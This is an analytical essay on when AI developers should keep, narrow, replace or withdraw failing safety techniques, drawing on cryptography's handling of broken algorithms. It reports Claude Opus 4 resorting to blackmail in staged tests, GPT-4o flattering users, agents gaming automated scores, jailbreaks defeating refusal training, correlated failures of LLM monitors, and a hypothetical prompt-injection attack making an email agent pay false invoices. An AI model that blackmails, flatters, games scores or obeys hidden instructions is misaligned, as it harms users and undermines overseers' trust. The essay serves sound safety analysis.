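In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It also told organisations to "aggressively" speed up their move to those standards, starting with critical systems.

That urgency came partly from an announcement the day before, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted a faster switch. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement names no affected algorithm and doesn't seem to address these private disclosures. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older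 methods. The existing timetable, published only five weeks earlier in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), allowed them until 2035.

Outsiders can therefore assess the published lattice attack but not the secret discoveries. Secrecy may give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems before attackers know where to look. But Soghoian worries that people who are guessing will rush their upgrades and cause failures, the risk Ryan had warned about.

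### What AI safety has and lacks by comparison

AI developers rarely make a claim as exact as "2¹²⁸ steps". The nearest equivalents, such as the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, depend heavily on the attacker. Cryptographers could also use the attack on HAWK-256 to calculate how much strength the larger versions had lost, but nobody has a comparable formula for using attacks on a small language model to predict how safe a large one is.

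A precise security claim can still be unproven, though. Confidence in SIKE had rested largely on experts' failure to break it, much as confidence in an AI safeguard does. But SIKE's claim was clear enough for one result to refute it, while a reported failure of an AI safeguard can be disputed over whether the model's answer was harmful.

Public attack contests in AI safety, such as Anthropic's bounty for its classifiers, usually cover one company's system for a limited time, whereas HAWK's full design had been open to attack since 2022. CIRG asks AI companies to report which cryptographic systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each. Similar reports on failed jailbreaks would help outsiders judge how much confidence to place in a safeguard that has survived attacks.

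AI developers are less prepared than cryptographers to replace a technique that fails. NIST had SHA-2 ready before anyone attacked SHA-1, but AI developers have no proven substitute for refusal training. Some safeguards are easier to replace. Anthropic, for example, can update its separate classifiers without retraining the assistant. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends a similar approach for cryptography, in which systems can change algorithms without interrupting their work.

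Cryptography isn't fully prepared either. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattice mathematics, and that NIST hasn't finished its non-lattice backup for ML-KEM, which is used to exchange keys. Well-designed hybrids reduce this risk because they stay secure as long as either of their methods does, a guarantee that layers of safeguards around a chatbot don't provide.

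Cryptography and AI safety differ most in who can withdraw a technique. NIST can remove an algorithm from its standards, and after 2030 the US government will not buy components that still use SHA-1. NIST can't force private companies to follow, but browser makers and certificate authorities could make SHA-1 useless on the public web. AI companies normally decide for themselves whether to withdraw a safety technique. NIST gave eight years' notice for SHA-1, which is twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, so a body with NIST's role in AI safety would have to work much faster.

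## Criteria for keeping, restricting or dropping a technique

No standards body like NIST tells AI developers when to give up a safety technique, so each company or research group decides for itself. The table compares six such decisions. It leaves out the backdoor experiments because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and had nothing to withdraw.

| Case | Claim under test | Evidence | Response | What they withdrew |
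|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image defences | The network labels pictures correctly even when an attacker alters them | Retests defeated most defences, but adversarial training kept its modest score | Researchers dropped most defences and agreed on rules for testing | Most of the methods |
| Redwood's injury classifier | Adversarial training can make failures extremely rare, even under attack | Attackers needed 44 minutes instead of 20, but still succeeded | Redwood corrected its account and ended the project | The claim |
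| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests even when someone tries to defeat the training | The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested | Developers changed the training and added other safeguards | Neither the method nor the models |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra | The model is fit for release | GPT-4o flattered its users, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in alignment tests | OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, held back GPT-6.1 Astra and tightened its release conditions | The models |
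| Claude and blackmail | Safety training on chats carries over to work as an agent | Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of staged runs | Anthropic trained later models differently | The claim and part of the method |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | SAE features help detect harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts | A simple linear probe did better | Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority | The method, for most purposes |

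People gave up a whole method only where little depended on it. Most of the failed image defences existed only in research papers, and no product relied on DeepMind's SAEs. Refusal training was already part of assistants with millions of users, and their developers kept it. OpenAI withdrew one model and held back another, but it continued to train models by reward. Cryptographers dropped SIKE faster than SHA-1, largely because far fewer systems depended on it.

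### Why techniques outlast their failures

Developers may keep a technique that has been shown to fail because they have nothing better, and this explanation fits the cases well. Image researchers could drop the other defences because adversarial training worked better, and DeepMind could set SAEs aside because linear probes were more accurate. Nobody has offered an equally practical replacement for refusal training.

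Dung and Mai discuss two proposed alternatives. Scientist AI would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined result. Dung and Mai think both have few general weaknesses but a high "safety tax", meaning that a developer gives up a lot, usually performance, to make the system safe. They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and they know of no leading system that anyone has trained by iterated amplification. So developers may have substitutes, but using them would mean giving up more than they are willing to. Even a substitute with a low safety tax may not get developers to drop a failed technique promptly, since SHA-1 stayed in use for years after SHA-2 was ready.

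A technique may also be kept because it does something else well. Dung and Mai note that RLHF makes models more helpful and less likely to insult people, which companies want whether or not they worry about catastrophic risk. SAEs are good for exploring models, so researchers kept them in a smaller role. But a technique can be kept without a second use. The only purpose of Anthropic's classifiers is to block harmful content, and Anthropic has kept improving them even though they use computing power and stop some harmless requests.

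Commercial interest only partly explains why failed techniques stay in use. It probably helped the faulty GPT-4o update reach the public, since OpenAI had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. But the company began withdrawing that update within days and later held back a flagship model. Academic researchers kept publishing image defences that shared a flaw for years, though few had a product to protect.

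Reluctance to admit error is the explanation these cases support least. Redwood corrected its own account, DeepMind published results that counted against its SAEs, and twelve of the thirteen teams whose image defences failed in 2020 confirmed the failures. This evidence is biased, though, because a group that hides a failure leaves no public case to study. Redwood's first account was also too positive.

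### Lakatos on when to persist

Sticking with an idea after it fails is sometimes reasonable, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to work out when. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he objected to Karl Popper's view that scientists should be able to say in advance what result would make them give up a theory, arguing that good scientists don't work like this. When Newton published his theory, it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion, and Lakatos thought that some Newtonians would have been baffled if Popper had asked them what would change their minds.

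Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws. When a prediction fails, they change other assumptions, which form a "protective belt" around the core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives two conditions for a progressive programme. Each new version must predict something that no earlier version or rival predicted, and some of these predictions must come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared after his death. In a degenerating programme, the new predictions fail or there aren't any, and supporters only adjust the theory to fit known facts.

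Anthropic's first attempt to stop the blackmail looks degenerating by this standard, because the improvement didn't extend to a broader assessment. The next attempt assumed instead that Claude needed to learn the reasons for good conduct. If that was right, training on chats in which Claude gave users ethical advice should also improve its behaviour as an agent, and it did. Kutasov and colleagues reported this after trying several kinds of training data, so it is less impressive than if they had written down the prediction beforehand, but it is still the kind of success Lakatos meant. A harder test is whether the new training also helps in the scenarios that Lynch and colleagues built in 2026.

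SAE researchers boldly predicted that probes using a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar prompts better than ordinary probes, and the prediction failed. At that point the programme was degenerating in Lakatos's sense, at least as a way to build better detectors. Lakatos allowed that such programmes can recover, and the later finding that many features of small SAEs reappear in larger ones is a modest step towards recovery.

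Lakatos thought new research programmes deserve patience because they may take decades to succeed. He also thought researchers could honestly persist with a degenerating programme, as long as its record stays public. A research group can follow this advice, but a developer can't ask its users to put up with decades of failures. A developer should therefore decide separately whether to keep studying a technique and whether to keep relying on it.

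### Questions to ask after a failure

A developer first needs to identify which claim the result refutes. Jailbreaks, for example, refuted the claim that refusal training works in the worst case, but hardly affected the claim that it works in the average case. Otherwise, the developer may drop a useful technique or keep making a claim that has been refuted.

Poor execution may also explain a failure, as Redwood argued about its classifier. This defence is fair if the developer can name the mistake, fix it and say beforehand what result would count against the method next time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a method can work. Suppose also that a workable method succeeds in 30% of careless attempts and 80% of careful ones, while an unworkable method always fails. One careless failure should lower the developer's estimate only from 60% to about 51%. If a careful second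 attempt also fails, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

A failure that keeps returning on new models and after repairs probably comes from the method itself. Refusal training keeps failing against attackers in this way, and a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor. The blackmail case is less clear. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, but Lynch and colleagues found other kinds of unauthorised behaviour in later Claude models. Whether the failure has returned therefore depends on how broadly one defines it. A developer should choose that definition before testing a repair, because a narrow one can make almost any repair look complete.

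How much a failure matters depends on how people will use the system. GPT-4o's flattery affected ordinary conversations, so OpenAI needed to act within days. Claude's blackmail, which happened only in staged tests, was a good reason to change the training before giving Claude more power as an agent, but a weaker reason to withdraw the model immediately. Uses also change over time, as OpenAI found when people began asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

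The developer also has to consider what would happen without the technique. If a company stopped using RLHF because of jailbreaks, ordinary users would again see offensive or useless answers, and attacks would become easier. OpenAI could give up its GPT-4o update with little loss because a better version was ready. Dung and Mai recommend keeping other methods in reserve for such situations. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, a training method that made this less likely would help.

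A weak safeguard can do more harm than good if people trust it too much. After adversarial training, for example, some of the backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* looked safer than they were. To check for this problem, a developer can ask what people would do if the technique didn't exist. If they would require a person to approve each risky action, and that would prevent more harm than the technique does, dropping the technique may be safer. Often the developer can instead keep the technique and bring back the precaution.

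### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often respond to a failure by pointing to their other safeguards. Those safeguards help only if they work when the first one doesn't. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together in one case out of ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, and the other nine add no protection to the first.

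Most real safeguards probably fall between these extremes. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a common cause, such as a language that neither handles well, defeats both in 5% of cases. In the other 95% of cases, each fails with a probability q that brings its total to 10%:

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10

This makes q about 0.053. If the two are independent in those other cases, the probability that both fail is:

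0.05 + 0.95 × q² ≈ 0.053

They therefore fail together about 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. Nuclear engineers do similar calculations for backup equipment. A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple model in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In this example β is 0.5. According to the handbook, the model is useful when data on common causes are scarce. Nuclear plants usually use more detailed models.

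Adding more safeguards with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

*SAGE* (2026) proves in general that extra layers can't guarantee a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause. Reducing the common cause is more useful. If the common cause defeated both safeguards in 1% of cases instead of 5%, they would fail together about 1.8% of the time, even if each still failed 10% of the time overall.

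*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect in safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing one judge with a set of fixed rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

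A safeguard's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

The size of the rules' advantage depends on whether a judge that refers an action to a person is counted as catching it. If not, adding the rules to three judges caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions, while adding a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more. If so, the rules usually caught three more and the fourth judge none. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt. The rules missed over half the harmful actions in a set from areas they weren't written for, and someone who knew the rules could probably evade them even more often.

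Shared mistakes seem common across language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that it could weaken plans to have AI systems check one another.

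*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later version of the experiment with AI coding agents also found many shared failures.

Dung and Mai examined which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They compared RLHF with a version that uses feedback from an AI system, and with weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three share five of the seven failure modes in the analysis, so combining them adds little protection. They all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities, and assume that it is easier to judge an answer than to produce one.

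Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only failure mode that clearly affects both is that a model may generalise dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different situations, even if it fails more often.

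This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They record whether a failure mode applies to a technique but not how often it would occur. Their table is also inconsistent with their text in places. For example, the table marks deception and collusion as not applying to iterated amplification, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Measurements like Yang's are better evidence when a developer can get them, though they can't cover failures that nobody has seen yet.

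### Choosing what to do

The answers to these questions can support five actions.

| Action | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the technique | The result doesn't refute any claim that people rely on | Adversarial training for images, which held up on retesting |
| Narrow the claim | A broad claim has failed, but a smaller one still holds | SAEs, which DeepMind kept for exploring models |
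| Add a safeguard | The technique helps, its failures still matter, and the new safeguard fails in different cases | Refusal training with separate classifiers |
| Replace the technique | The failure survives fair attempts at repair, and an alternative does better in independent tests | Training Claude on dilemmas like the test, which gave way to teaching the reasons |
| Halt deployment | The failure could do serious harm in expected use, and nothing else available would prevent it | GPT-4o's update and GPT-6.1 Astra |

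A developer can combine several of these actions, but it should consider a halt first, because people remain exposed to the possible fault while it investigates. A halt also needs less evidence than a permanent replacement, because the developer can reverse it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault is real, and a real fault would cause $50 million of harm in the next week. The expected harm is $5 million, so a one-week halt that costs $2 million is worth it, even though the alarm is probably false.

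This scheme takes its distinction between accidental and intentional harm from Narayanan and colleagues, its question about execution from Duhem's problem, and its question about shared failures from Dung and Mai. The criteria on recurrence, expected use, doing without the technique and false assurance are new proposals based on the cases. The way of matching the answers to the five actions is also new. Nobody has tested whether developers who follow the scheme make better decisions.

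### Setting the conditions in advance

A developer that waits for a failure before choosing its standards can easily choose ones that its favourite technique meets. It is better for the developer to write down beforehand what it claims about the technique, who will test the claim, what result would refute it and what will happen if it is refuted. Redwood set no such condition for adversarial training, and DeepMind's conditions for returning to SAEs were vague.

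A company could promise to stop relying on a filter for questions about biological weapons if outside testers find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. It then has to choose how many teams must succeed before it drops the filter. Suppose a team would break a sound filter 10% of the time and an unsound one 80% of the time. If only one team tests the filter and its success is enough, the company wrongly rejects 10% of sound filters and wrongly keeps 20% of unsound ones. If two independent teams test it and both must succeed, the company wrongly rejects only 1% of sound filters but wrongly keeps 36% of unsound ones. One success should be enough if a missed fault could kill people.

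The promise also needs an expiry date, so that the company can't keep the filter by never testing it. A company that wants to bring back a rejected technique should produce evidence at least as rigorous as the evidence against it, which is the standard Prasad and Ioannidis set for medicine. A date for final withdrawal helps too, as NIST's long retirement of SHA-1 suggests.

### Cheaper searches for a replacement

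Developers can keep a poor technique for years because finding a better one takes a lot of work. AI agents may now do some of that work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system in which five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct a known fault, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent proposes a training method and tries it on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scores the result and rejects methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities. The agents share their results and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

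The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. Their best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For every fault, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents hadn't seen.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost around $128, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the hardware for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

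The comparison favoured the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and the people couldn't revise their ideas. Trying so many methods also makes lucky results likely. If 150 useless methods each have a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will pass. The unseen tests are therefore better evidence than the scores the agents were trying to raise. The monitors also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

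Most of these experiments used small models. In an early trial on a larger one, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of automated audit, so the result may overstate how safe the model was in other situations.

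This makes the lack of a substitute a weaker reason to keep a technique, at least for faults that researchers can already measure. Checking a replacement is still expensive, and developers should spend some of what they save on new tests and outside attackers. Agents also can't search for a remedy to a fault that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, automated research could produce a convincing but wrong argument that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

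### A decision from start to finish

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads a business's email, writes replies and pays invoices. The company has trained the agent to ignore instructions that attackers hide in emails. In the company's own tests, which use a fixed list of old attacks, the agent obeys these instructions 1% of the time. Outside testers who adapt their attacks succeed 40% of the time, and some of their attacks make the agent pay a false invoice.

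Anyone can send the business an email, so this could easily happen in ordinary use. The company immediately stops the agent from paying invoices but lets it keep drafting replies for staff to check. It also withdraws its claim that the training protects customers from hidden instructions. The 1% figure still describes performance on the old attacks, but not on new ones.

The company finds that it had trained the agent on only a narrow range of attacks, so poor execution could explain part of the failure. Before retraining, it writes down that it will look for another method if adaptive attacks still succeed more than 10% of the time. It then retrains the agent on a wider range of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeed less often than before, but still 25% of the time, and a second model with the same training does no better.

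Without the training, the agent obeys 90% of hidden instructions, including very clumsy ones. The company therefore keeps the training for now and considers adding two safeguards. One is a language model that checks each email and misses 20% of attacks on average. If its failures were independent of the agent's, only 5% of attacks would get past both. But in the company's tests, it misses 55% of the attacks that fool the agent, so almost 14% would get past both.

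The other safeguard requires a person to approve any payment to a new account. In tests, real staff wrongly approve 2% of the false invoices that get past the agent. With this safeguard, only 0.5% of attacks would succeed. If the business receives 1,000 attacks a month, that is about five false payments, compared with nearly 140 with the language model. Five may still be too many, so the company also limits the size of each payment.

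Some customers had stopped checking invoices because they trusted the company's original claim. The company tells them about the failure and makes approval compulsory before it turns payments back on. It then starts an automated search for a better training method, keeps some tests hidden from the search, and asks the outside testers to attack the best method found. It will replace the current method only if the new one does better against those attacks. Outside testers must also recheck the whole system within six months, or payments will stop.

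### Objections to fixed criteria

Strict conditions could discourage developers from looking for failures. If finding a jailbreak means withdrawing a product, a company has a reason to test less or choose weaker testers, and a competitor that tests more carefully and reports honestly is at a disadvantage. Expiry dates help because a missing test then counts against the product too. But someone outside the company has to enforce the dates and check the quality of the tests, and few AI developers are subject to such oversight.

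The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. People can disagree about whether an attempt was careful, how broadly to define a failure, or what counts as expected use, and a company will tend to prefer the answers that let it carry on. Writing down the answers doesn't remove this bias, but it lets other people see which answer the decision depends on and challenge it, which is much harder when a company announces only its conclusion.

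Lakatos would also object to fixed conditions, because he thought that no quick test can identify the programmes that deserve to survive, and that "there is no refutation without a better theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he probably didn't mean that scientists must always keep a failed programme until a better one appears, since he seemed willing to abandon Marxism without a replacement. His view is still a good reason not to ban research on a technique after a few failures. It is a weaker reason to keep relying on the technique, because a developer with no adequate safeguard can instead delay a release or give the system less power.

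Six cases are a small basis for general rules. They come mostly from developers and researchers who published their failures, and none involved a catastrophe. A technique meant to prevent a very rare disaster might fail only once, so asking whether the failure recurs would be useless. For such dangers, a developer would have to act on staged tests and near misses, and accept that it will sometimes halt a safe system.
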